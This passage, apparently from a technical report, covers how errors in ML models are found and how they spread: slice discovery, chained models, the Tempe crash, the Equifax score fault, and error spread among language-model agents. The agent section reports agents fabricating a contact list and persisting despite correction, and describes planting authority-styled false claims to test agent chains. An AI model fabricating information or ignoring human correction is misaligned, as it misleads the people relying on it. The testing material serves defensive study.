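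Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how the tools choose examples. As in the earlier zebra example, a tool that looks for high error can leave out a group's successes, so a model may fail on the slice shown but do well on the whole concept it suggests. Suppose the lender's search returns 40 payslips, nearly all misread, and 30 of the misread ones have a coloured background. The staff conclude that the reader can't handle coloured payslips. But if the full dataset contains 2,000 coloured payslips and the reader misread only 50, its error rate on them is 2.5%, slightly lower than its average. The search found 30 of the 50 mistakes and left out almost all of the 1,950 correct readings.

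A discovered slice is a hypothesis, which somebody must test on fresh examples of the whole concept. In the payslip case, testing a random sample of coloured payslips would have settled the matter. This answers the objection, but it makes a tool's output of little use to a team that can't label more data.

The study was small and used everyday photographs and participants without specialist knowledge. The researchers could not test 44 descriptions because too few photographs matched them, so the results are least informative about rare groups. The study is still good evidence that a convincing slice can mislead people, since the students were wrong roughly a quarter of the time even with the better tool.

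### A working procedure

The lender could search for unknown weaknesses in its reader as follows.

1. Divide the labelled payslips into two halves at random, keeping all payslips from the same applicant together. Otherwise near-copies could appear in both halves and make a chance pattern look confirmed.
2. Run the search on the first half only. With 2,000 labelled payslips, this half would contain about 30 misread ones, some 16 of them irregular. Staff can look through 30 by hand, so software becomes more useful when there are hundreds.
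3. Ask two or three people to describe each slice separately. A description should let someone decide whether a new payslip belongs without seeing the reader's answer. "Shows more than one employer" does this, but "looks complicated" does not.
4. Use each description to collect new payslips from recent applications, and record the correct incomes before looking at the reader's output. Include payslips that fit the description but look unlike the original failures, because these are most likely to show that it is too broad.
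5. Measure the reader's accuracy on everything in the second half that fits the description, and separately on the new payslips. Set the size of gap that counts, and the statistical test, beforehand.

The second half would contain about 50 irregular payslips, enough to confirm a gap as large as the reader's. The new payslips then give a more precise estimate of the gap's size.

If a description fails, the staff can revise it, but they need new data to test the revision. After confirming a slice, they can remove it and search the remaining data again, since a large weakness may hide smaller ones.

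### When to stop, and what an empty result means

The amount of labelled data limits how small a slice a search can find. Suppose a pattern becomes noticeable after about ten similar errors. A slice with 0.5% of applicants and a 30% error rate would produce ten errors in about 6,700 payslips, which would take about 220 hours to label. With only 1,000 payslips, the staff would see one or two such errors and have no reason to connect them.

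The lender can reasonably stop searching when any remaining slice large enough to find would do too little harm to justify the labelling, or when several candidates in a row have not held up on fresh data. If a small slice could do serious harm, the lender should deliberately collect examples of it instead of repeating the same search. A change in the reader or in who applies is a reason to search again.

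A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is no blind spot. Wang and colleagues point out that the data must contain the kind of error the search is meant to find. If one applicant in 1,000 has a particular kind of payslip, a random sample of 1,000 payslips has a 37% chance of including none. The embedding may also fail to represent the property that matters. For example, a general-purpose image network might not separate payslips that differ only in whether the pay is weekly or monthly.

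Tools miss failures even when the data contain them. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to have a serious blind spot or none, and uses a tool that finds 36% of blind spots, as Domino did in its benchmark, and never gives a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the probability of a blind spot is still 0.32/(0.32 + 0.5), or 39%. The detection rate for payslips could be higher or lower, but the lender can get some idea of it by checking whether the tool finds a weakness that staff already know about, such as the irregular payslips. If the tool misses that weakness, an empty result is very weak evidence that the model has no other blind spots.

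Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give practitioners a false sense of security, and advise them to keep running standard evaluations on representative, accurately labelled data. A lender that finds nothing should record how many payslips it searched, which method and embedding it used, and the smallest slice it could realistically have found. A later reviewer can assess "No slice above 5% of applicants found in 1,000 payslips", but could easily take "no blind spots found" to mean that the model has none.

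## Following an error from one model to the next

The lender now knows that its document reader misreads about three in ten irregular payslips. The lender does not know how many of those applicants get a different loan decision as a result, because each income figure goes through two more models before the lender decides. Multiplying the models' accuracies gives a rough forecast, but correcting the document reader's output and running the later models again gives a better answer.

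### What can happen to an upstream error

When an error in one model affects the outputs of later models, engineers call it error propagation. Suppose an applicant earns £2,400 a month from two jobs, and the document-reading model finds only the £1,800 from the first. The income model then underestimates what the applicant can afford, and the risk model declines the loan. If the applicant had asked for a smaller loan, £1,800 might have been enough, and the error would not have changed the decision.

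An error can also grow. For an applicant just above the risk model's cut-off, a £10 misreading can turn an approval into a refusal. The fraud model receives the same misreading and may treat a low figure as a sign that the applicant exaggerated their income.

The effect is hardest to predict when the error produces an input unlike anything in the downstream model's training data. If the reader misses a decimal point and reports £240,000 a month, for example, the income model's output could be almost anything. A simple limit on income would catch that error, but not an odd combination of ordinary values, such as a full-time salary with the tax deduction of someone who works a few hours a week.

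For small errors there is a useful approximation. If the income model calculates *f*(*x*) from an income *x*, and the risk model calculates a score *g* from the result, an error *e* in the income changes the score by about

g′(f(x)) × f′(x) × e,

where *f*′ and *g*′ are the slopes, meaning how much each model's output changes per unit of input. Suppose the income model adds 30p to its estimate for every extra £1 of income, and the risk model adds a tenth of a point for every extra £1 of that estimate. Missing £600 of income then costs the applicant 600 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 18 points. Whether this matters depends on how far the applicant is from the cut-off.

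### Accuracy along a chain

Suppose the reader, the income model and the risk model are each right for 97% of applicants, their errors are independent, and any error makes the final result wrong. The chain is then right for 0.97³, or about 91.3%, of applicants.

Now suppose that all three models have the reader's split between ordinary and irregular payslips, and that they err independently within each group.

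| Applicants | Each model's accuracy | Accuracy of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| With ordinary payslips | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| With irregular payslips | 68.5% | 32.1% |
| All | 97% | 92.4% |

The chain gets 92.4% of results right, slightly more than the 91.3% in the simple forecast, yet two-thirds of the applicants with irregular payslips get a spoiled result. Both happen because the three models' errors now fall more often on the same people, and a second error does no further damage to a result that is already wrong. A manager who looked only at the overall figure might well be pleased, although about 3,400 of the 7,600 spoiled results would belong to the 5% of applicants with irregular payslips.

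The 32% is an illustration and could be far from the true figure. Many errors don't spoil the result, as the smaller loan showed. The models' errors may also be dependent within a group, since some irregular payslips are harder than others. The chain would be right for 68.5% of irregular payslips if all three models failed on the same ones, but only 5.5% if no two models failed on the same one. The same reasoning puts the chain's overall accuracy between 91% and 97%, so the overall figure gives little indication of how badly the chain does on irregular payslips.

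The later models don't receive the payslip, so they may not share the reader's gap in accuracy between regular and irregular payslips either. They may be less accurate for applicants with irregular payslips for a different reason, such as a shortage of people with irregular pay in the lender's past records, or they may do no worse than usual. If each were 97% accurate for everyone, the chain would be right for 0.685 × 0.97² = 64% of applicants with irregular payslips.

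How the lender measured each model also matters. If it tested the income model on incomes from the reader, the 97% already reflects some of the reader's mistakes, so multiplying counts them twice. If it used verified incomes, the 97% doesn't measure how the model handles wrong ones.

### Replacing one output with the correct answer

The lender can avoid most of these assumptions with component substitution, which means replacing one component's output with the correct answer and rerunning everything after it.

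1. Run a sample of applications through the whole chain, and save each model's output as well as the final decision.
2. Replace the reader's incomes with the correct ones, change nothing else, and run the income and risk models again.
3. Compare the two decisions for each applicant, and count the changes separately for each slice and in each direction.

The staff already have correct incomes for the payslips in their earlier tests. Suppose the substitution gives these results.

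| Payslips | Tested | Misread | Decisions that change | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,900 | 29 | 3 | 150 |
| Irregular | 920 | 290 | 116 | 630 |

Correcting a misreading changes the decision for 40% of the misread irregular payslips but only about 10% of the misread ordinary ones. Applicants with irregular payslips therefore suffer about half of the reader's errors but 81% of the changed decisions. (Three changes are too few for a precise estimate. The true figure for ordinary payslips could be anywhere from about 30 to 440 a year.)

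The direction of each changed decision matters because opposite changes can cancel out in the approval rate. If using the correct incomes turned 60 refusals into approvals and 56 approvals into refusals, the rate would hardly move, even though the reader's errors had changed the decisions for 116 people.

The test shows how the reader's errors affect decisions, but not whether the new decisions are right, since the risk model can misjudge an applicant even when it has the correct income. The lender also can't replace the risk model's outputs with correct answers, because it has none for the applicants it refused.

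### Three components of a captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied this method to a system that captioned photographs. A visual detector used a vocabulary of 1,000 words to list what was in the picture. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned those words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compared the captions with the picture and chose one.

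Paid online workers rated the captions for 1,000 photographs and found 57.8% satisfactory. Other workers then corrected each component's output by fixing the detector's word list, removing captions that were clumsy or made no sense, or picking the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers put each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components and had workers rate the new captions.

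| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The test contradicted the system designers' assumption that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. But even a perfect reranker could not have helped with the 19.2% of photographs for which most workers found no suitable caption among the ten on offer.

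The language model's 3% probably understates its importance, because the workers only removed its bad captions and did not write better ones. Its weaknesses also limited the gains from correcting the detector. For one photograph, the word "horse" was on the list before and after correction, but the language model produced no caption that described the unusual scene. Nushi and colleagues concluded that a better detector would need a better language model. They call such components entangled, and recommend correcting them both separately and together to see how much of the gain depends on the combination.

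Sometimes a correct input made the result worse. When workers corrected only the activities in the word lists, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. A difference of seven photographs in 1,000 could be noise in the ratings, but individual cases are clearer. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". After workers corrected the list, the caption became less accurate because the language model gave a bear in glasses too low a probability and wrote about a person.

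A real update can make decisions worse in the same way, for instance if the later model has learned to compensate for the old mistakes. The lender should therefore look closely at any applicant for whom the correct income seems to produce a worse decision.

The full set of corrections cost $1,850, including $900 for checking the language model's captions. The method works only if people can read and correct what one component passes to the next. This is easy when the output is an income or a list of words, harder with the long messages that language-model agents exchange, and impractical with an embedding.

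If nobody has the correct answers, engineers can substitute other imperfect components instead. Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019), in *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, studied image-classification systems in which each step could use any of several algorithms. For a given step, they tried each algorithm in turn, adjusted the rest of the system to suit it, and calculated

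error contribution = average error across the algorithms − lowest error of any complete system.

Suppose the lender tried three readers, the chain's error rates were 8%, 10% and 15%, and no other set-up did better than 8%. The reader's contribution would be the average error rate minus the best one, or 11 − 8 = 3 percentage points. This shows that the choice of reader matters, but it doesn't measure how much the lender would gain from a perfect one. If all three readers misread irregular payslips equally often, the contribution could be close to zero even though the blind spot remained.

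### Errors that fade with time

Loan applications arrive one by one, but a self-driving car processes a continuous stream of images, and one bad image can affect several later outputs. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, model this as a temporary rise in the downstream error rate. They distinguish primary errors, which a component makes through its own limitations, from propagated errors, which an upstream error triggers. With one upstream component, the downstream error rate at time *t* is

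λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α exp(−β(t − tⱼ)),

where the sum covers every upstream error at an earlier time tⱼ. The constant λ₀ is the rate of primary errors, α is the jump in the rate after each upstream error, and β is the speed at which the effect fades. If α is 0.2 errors per second and β is 0.5 per second, an upstream error raises the downstream rate by 0.2 at first and by half as much after 1.4 seconds. In total it causes an average of α/β = 0.4 extra errors.

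A log of errors doesn't show which ones were propagated, but the model can estimate the probability that each one was. If the baseline error rate λ₀ is 0.1 and recent upstream errors add 0.3, a downstream error at that moment has a 0.1/0.4 = 25% chance of being primary rather than propagated. An engineer can use such estimates to decide which component to repair.

The researchers tested the model on a simulated car. One detector used camera images and another used lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Both sent their output to a component that located objects on the road. The researchers injected errors into the detectors at rates based on earlier studies of bad weather, such as 40% for the camera detector and 25% for the lidar detector in snow. In four scenarios (clear weather, snow, rain and fog), the weather stayed the same for 200 seconds. In three others, the snow, rain or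 fog came and went. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times, fitted the model to the first 180 seconds, and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

In all seven scenarios, the model had a lower average prediction error than three standard reliability models that ignore propagation. Its advantage was small in steady weather, when errors arrived at a stable rate that simpler models could also predict. It was much larger in intermittent weather. The final 20 seconds of those runs fell within a burst of injected errors, which favours a model that responds to recent upstream errors over one that fits a smooth trend.

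These results come only from simulation, and the model's assumptions may not hold on the road. It treats the rate of primary errors as constant, so if fog impaired the detectors and the locating component separately, the model could wrongly count the locating errors as propagated from the detectors. Component substitution would reveal this, because correcting the detectors' output would not remove the locating errors. The fading effect also fits a car, which soon gets a fresh image, better than a lender, where a misread income stays in the database and its effect does not fade until somebody corrects it.

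### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a detailed timeline of what the car's software did.

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its class and its tracking history, the record of where it had been. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. It treated objects in the "other" class as stationary.

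| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
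| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car had detected the woman more than four seconds before the software recognised an emergency, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. A test that only counted wrong labels would not have measured the harm done by changing labels. The software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

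The path-prediction error was only part of what went wrong. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The software also delayed braking for one second after it detected the emergency, as Uber had designed it to do. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. When Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. A working safeguard downstream could therefore have greatly reduced the effects of the error.

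Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But the software had changed in several ways at once, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. A substitution test would isolate that effect by restoring the history and leaving the rest of the old software unchanged.

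### Equifax's credit scores

Equifax, one of the largest American credit-reporting companies, sells credit scores to lenders. It also sells attributes, the facts about a borrower's record that scoring models use to calculate a score. In a consent order, the CFPB (2025), the US regulator of consumer finance, described how an error in the attributes reached lenders.

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that ran scoring models. Some date-dependent attributes, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, then used a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring models, including FICO's, turned the incorrect attributes into incorrect scores, which Equifax sold to lenders. In some cases it also sold the incorrect attributes, so scores that other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. The error lasted until 8 April according to the order,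 but Equifax (2022) says it was over by 6 April.

This was a software fault. According to the CFPB's web page summary, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), the company had put "test code" on a live server. The scoring models applied their usual calculations to wrong figures, so the error was not a learned blind spot. But a learned error in an upstream model could reach lenders by the same route. A lender would have had little reason to question a score that was 25 points too low, because it would still look like an ordinary score.

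Equifax found that the error had lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, including 139,000 people whose scores fell by at least 25. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren cites early reports that about 12% of scores may have been affected. The effect on loans is less certain. The CFPB says thousands of people may have been offered worse terms. Equifax says only a small number may have received a different decision, which suits the company but is plausible. If a lender's cut-off is 620, a 25-point drop leads to a refusal for someone with a score of 630 but may change nothing for someone with a score of 700.

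Equifax could recalculate the scores, but the effect of a corrected score depended on each lender's rules. The company told people who thought the error had affected them to contact their lender. A lender could reliably find the people it had treated wrongly, by rerunning its decisions with the corrected scores, only if it had stored the original score and other inputs with each application.

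## Errors in chains of language-model agents

In the chains described so far, one model mostly passes another a number, a label or a list. Language models can also pass each other ordinary sentences. A mistake in a sentence is harder to trace, because the next model may copy it, reword it, build on it, correct it or leave it out.

### Agents and free text

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, uses a tool such as a web search or a database, observes the result and plans the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Gradient Institute prepared the report for the Australian government.

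Suppose the lender also sells insurance that covers loan repayments when a borrower is too ill to work, and three agents handle the claims. An intake agent summarizes the claim form and the doctor's letter. An assessment agent compares the summary with the policy, and a decision agent pays or refuses the claim.

If the summary gives 3 March as the first day of illness, the date may come from the letter or the model may have invented it, and the wording doesn't show which. The assessment agent may then write that the illness is "confirmed" from 3 March, and two agents will appear to agree although only one of them has read the letter. If the intake agent instead leaves the date out, there is no empty field to show that it is missing.

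*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of language models with ordinary networks of computers. Engineers who design those networks often assume that failures are well defined, as when a machine stops responding. A language model can fail by sending a message with the wrong meaning, and its failures may occur on some runs but not others.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a set of files. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

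### One false notice in six systems

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single false statement spreads between agents. They tested six popular frameworks (software packages for connecting agents), putting an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as adopting the error if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some systems where an agent was assigned to review the others' work.

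How the agents were connected affected how the error spread. In a chain, it moved from one agent to the next. In a star, where a central agent coordinates the workers, it reached all the workers soon after the central agent adopted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to each other, it reached nearly every agent within three steps.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula for sᵢ(t), the probability that agent *i* holds the error at round *t*:

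sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

The product Π covers every agent *j* whose messages reach agent *i*. β is the probability that a message from an agent with the error passes it on, and δ is the probability that an agent drops the error in a given round. If β is 0.37, an agent that receives a message from one affected agent has a 37% chance of adopting the error. If it receives messages from three, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%.

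| Layout | β | δ | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

A single message was less likely to pass on the error in a mesh than in any other layout, but almost every agent adopted the error because each one heard it from several others. The values of δ mean that agents hardly ever dropped the error once they had it. The curves match the data closely, but the researchers fitted β and δ separately for each layout. The formula therefore describes the spread well, but the match is weaker evidence that it could predict the spread in a new system.

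They also derive a warning sign, βρ > δ, that an error will grow at first. Here ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections reinforce each other. For four agents that all read one another's messages, ρ is 3, so βρ is 0.37 × 3 = 1.11, far above the δ of 0.025. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the test would give no warning even though an error can travel from the first agent to the last.

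How far an error spreads in a star depends heavily on where it starts. An error planted in the central agent reached the whole system in both star frameworks, but one planted in a worker produced infection rates of only 10% and 16%. A tester with little time should therefore start with the central agent.

How the researchers planted the error matters even more. In a separate experiment they inserted false claims as ordinary messages, and in most settings the claim reached the final result in under 12% of runs (the highest rate was 47%). When they added phrases such as "per company policy", the rate rose to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth. The standing instructions in the main experiment also carry authority, since developers train models to follow them. The finding that an error reaches every agent therefore applies best to errors that look official, such as an outdated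 policy document, and less well to casual mistakes.

### Predicting a system's response from its agents

The formula above uses a single β for a whole system, although some agents are more easily misled than others. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each agent separately and combine the results, a method they call Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

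REPA runs each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model then scores how much each agent's input and output changed, with separate scores from 0 to 1 for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. REPA uses many such pairs of runs to estimate two matrices, or tables of multipliers, for each agent. The first describes how changes in the source and in earlier agents' messages combine in the agent's input. The second describes how a change in the input alters the output, including how one kind of error turns into another.

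Suppose a wrong date in a doctor's letter changes the intake agent's input by 0.6 on the factual scale. The agent passes on half of any factual change and adds invented content equal to a fifth of that change, so its output changes by 0.30 on the factual scale and 0.12 on the invented-content scale. The assessment agent passes on 80% of any factual change and turns a tenth of any invented content into further factual error. Its output therefore changes by 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.252 on the factual scale, less than half the original change. If the assessment agent also read the letter, REPA would include the letter's direct effect on that agent's input.

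Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six layouts, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a single matrix fitted directly from the planted error to the final output. REPA's advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the response, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the single matrix. It is therefore better for deciding which set-up is more vulnerable than for estimating how many answers will be wrong.

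The quality of the scoring is also uncertain. The scoring model agreed well with two stronger models on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on invented content (0.60), but the predictions are based on an earlier scoring procedure that this check did not cover.

REPA can also help find a faulty agent. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, REPA identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked for the largest local change. That method can flag an agent for a mistake it inherited.

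In the same experiments, a factual error did more harm when more agents received it. When all the agents that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, probably because the others still had the right facts. Letting the assessment agent read the doctor's letter could therefore help it catch the intake agent's mistakes, but not mistakes in the letter itself.

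### Agents that correct each other

Some experiments found that errors shrink along a chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. They planted no errors in these runs. They split each answer into individual claims and scored each claim against known facts, with higher scores for weaker support. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Of the claims they tracked from one agent to the next, agents corrected 35%, weakened 19% and made 7% worse.

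Part of this improvement comes from which model went last. The published averages imply that in these runs GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B third. In a separate test with different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, while GPT-5.3 averaged 0.42 when it went first. Going later therefore seems to have helped the same model, but by less than the main result suggests.

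Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Agents sometimes removed or distorted true statements while revising. A shorter summary of an insurance claim might score better and still leave out the fact that decides the claim.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, put 673 multiple-choice questions through a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and solved the question, and a critic reviewed the result. On questions from standardised exams, GPT-4o as planner gave 213 wrong answers in 526 attempts, but Barrak's accuracy figures imply that only 84 of the final answers were wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, the number of wrong answers fell only from 58 to 57. Gemini's mistakes were probably on harder questions, which the later agents couldn't answer either.

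Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. Barrak reports repair rates between 1% and 10%, but these appear to be percentages of all questions, including those with no error to repair. As percentages of the errors alone, the rates would be much higher in the GPT-4o case.

Noticing a mistake doesn't always lead to a correction. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, placed misbehaving agents in a four-player cooperative cooking game and ran 720 rounds. The teams eventually named nearly all the bad teammates, but recovered only when one message both named the bad teammate and diagnosed the situation. Prompting agents to name the source of trouble helped in the hardest case, but it reduced the performance of teams with no bad member by 37.5%.

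*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failures from real runs of multi-agent systems. Agents detected the fault in a third of the runs but never removed it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often a team catches a mistake and goes on to succeed.

Recovery should be easier when an error has a visible effect. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents recovered from between 3% and 26% of malformed requests to tools. They did so by noticing that an intended change had not happened or by comparing the request with the tool's required format. An agent has neither of these clues when a date is wrong but plausible.

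### Whether stronger models correct more

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes of its own, but these studies give little evidence that it corrects a larger share of the mistakes it receives. The largest model that Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate without planted errors, yet it still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received one. (It also had more correct answers to lose, so this doesn't show that it was easier to mislead.)

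*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model follows a wrong message from another agent. GPT-4o mini received a wrong answer from another agent along with independent evidence. On four sets of questions, it followed the wrong answer in 61% to 95% of cases. When it did, it usually could not have solved the question alone, and a more capable model would help. But in 6% to 23% of cases it followed the wrong answer even though it could have found the right one alone, and more knowledge would not necessarily prevent that.

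The models in these experiments are older or smaller than the best current ones, so the results may understate how well current systems correct errors. Buyers need to test the actual models in their own chain, and test them again after an upgrade.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting errors is convenient because the tester knows what is wrong and where it began. Planted errors can also look realistic. In *CORRECT* (2025), people shown an equal mix of planted and genuine agent errors could barely tell the two apart.

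How a model handles a planted mistake may be a poor guide to how it handles one it has just made, even when the planted mistake is realistic. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) generated multiplication mistakes that covered nearly all the kinds a model made by itself, but training on them failed to teach models to correct their own mistakes.

Planting errors early is reasonable because faults in the 95 natural failures tended to enter early, mostly as wrong decisions or fabrications about the state of the task. The wording of planted errors should also match what agents really write, given how much an official-sounding phrase changed the results in *From Spark to Fire*.

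Planted errors, however realistic, show only what happens after an agent makes a mistake. Measuring how often agents make mistakes requires runs without planted errors.

### The Gradient Institute framework

Reid and colleagues use the term *cascading reliability failure* for a wrong output that the next agent accepts as valid. They say it is more likely when agents hand over free text, when they share a base model and so may share its blind spots, or when nobody checks the final output against the original task. They suggest six controls for a system that belongs to a single organisation.

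| Control | Use in the lender's claims chain |
|---|---|
| Avoid an agent where a fixed workflow will do | Ordinary software checks that the policy was in force |
| Structured handoffs | The intake agent fills in set fields for policy number, first day of illness and amount |
| Check the result against the original task | A final check compares the decision with the claim form |
| Use different models | The assessment agent has a different base model from the intake agent |
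| Look for anomalies between stages | Software flags an illness that began before the policy did |
| Return to an earlier state | Staff can restart the claim from the last correct summary |

The report lists these options but doesn't test them, and other evidence supports some more than others. In Barrak's study, structured handoffs raised the accuracy of three Claude Sonnet 4 agents on programming questions from 61% to 98%, but made almost no difference on logic questions. They also made the chains two to three times as expensive as simple single-model runs. A required field ensures that the intake agent gives a date, but the date may still be wrong. Using different models doesn't guarantee that errors won't spread either, since the false belief in AI Village spread among agents from several companies.

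Errors are harder to trace and correct when the agents belong to several organisations. Suppose a doctor's surgery uses its own agent to answer the lender's questions. The surgery may use "start of illness" to mean the date of diagnosis, while the lender uses it to mean the first day off work. Each agent can then fill in the field correctly by its own organisation's definition and still enter a different date from the other. Neither organisation can inspect the other's agent or see all the messages that led to a mistake. Once the lender has sent medical data or the surgery has acted on a request, neither side can simply undo it.

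Reid and colleagues suggest that the organisations agree on definitions, keep a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, have both agents confirm the terms before a transaction, and allow a delay in which people can cancel it. They also recommend joint testing, because neither organisation can test the whole system alone. If that isn't possible, the lender can build a plausible imitation of the surgery's agent, though the result will depend on how good the imitation is. There may be no agreement with an unknown agent on the open internet, and they advise treating such agents as potentially hostile.

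### A test plan for the claims chain

The lender could test its three claims agents as follows.

1. Make a copy of the chain that can't pay anyone or contact customers. Choose 200 past claims at random and have two experienced people agree on the right decision for each.
2. Run the claims without planted errors and save every message. Record each natural mistake and the agent that made it. Repeat each claim a few times, since the output may vary, but don't count five runs of one claim as five separate claims.
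3. Plant one error at a time, modelled on the natural ones. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) offers useful patterns, such as another patient's identifier or a date shifted by 180 days. These values have the right format, so a format check won't catch them.
4. Vary where the error enters and how it sounds. Put a wrong date in the doctor's letter, then only in the intake agent's summary. Try it as a bare statement, then with a phrase such as "confirmed by head office".
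5. For each later agent, record whether it adopts, corrects, questions or omits the error, and whether the final decision changes. People should check a sample of the scores. The automated judge in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) penalised agents for reporting another agent's mistake.
6. Add one control at a time and repeat the runs both with and without planted errors. A control that makes agents more suspicious may catch more mistakes and also spoil claims that were fine.

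If the surgery's agent takes part, the lender should add cases in which that agent replies late, contradicts the letter or uses a different definition of the start of illness.

Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives an estimate of the harm. Suppose the intake agent gets the date wrong in 4 of the 200 ordinary runs, or 2%, and a wrong date planted in its summary changes 60 of 200 decisions, or 30%. If planted and natural errors have similar effects, wrong dates change about 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6% of decisions. A lender with 5,000 claims a year would decide about 30 of them differently because of wrong dates.

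Most of the uncertainty comes from having only four natural mistakes to estimate from. The true rate of wrong dates could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%, or 12 to 75 changed decisions a year. The uncertainty in the 30% figure adds much less. The lender would therefore learn more from having someone compare the dates in another thousand intake summaries with those in the doctors' letters, which takes no special expertise, than from planting more errors.

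## Measuring failures that several models share

Models can also fail on the same input without passing anything to each other. Suppose the lender buys a second document reader from another vendor, runs both readers on every payslip, and has staff check any payslip for which the readers report different incomes. An error then gets through only if both readers report the same wrong income.

If each reader is 97% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.09% of payslips (0.03 × 0.03), or 90 of the 100,000 a year. Suppose instead that the second reader has the same weak slice as the first, and that their errors are independent only within each type of payslip.

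| Payslips | Applications a year | Chance that both readers are wrong | Both wrong, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95,000 | 0.015² = 0.02% | 21.4 |
| Irregular | 5,000 | 0.315² = 9.9% | 496.1 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.52% | 517.5 |

Both readers now fail on about 518 applications, nearly six times as many, and 96% of these come from people with irregular payslips. The second reader gets 98.5% of the first one's mistakes on ordinary payslips right, but only 68.5% of its mistakes on irregular ones. (Two wrong readers may report different incomes, which staff would still notice, so 518 is the most that could get through.)

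### Inputs that differ in difficulty

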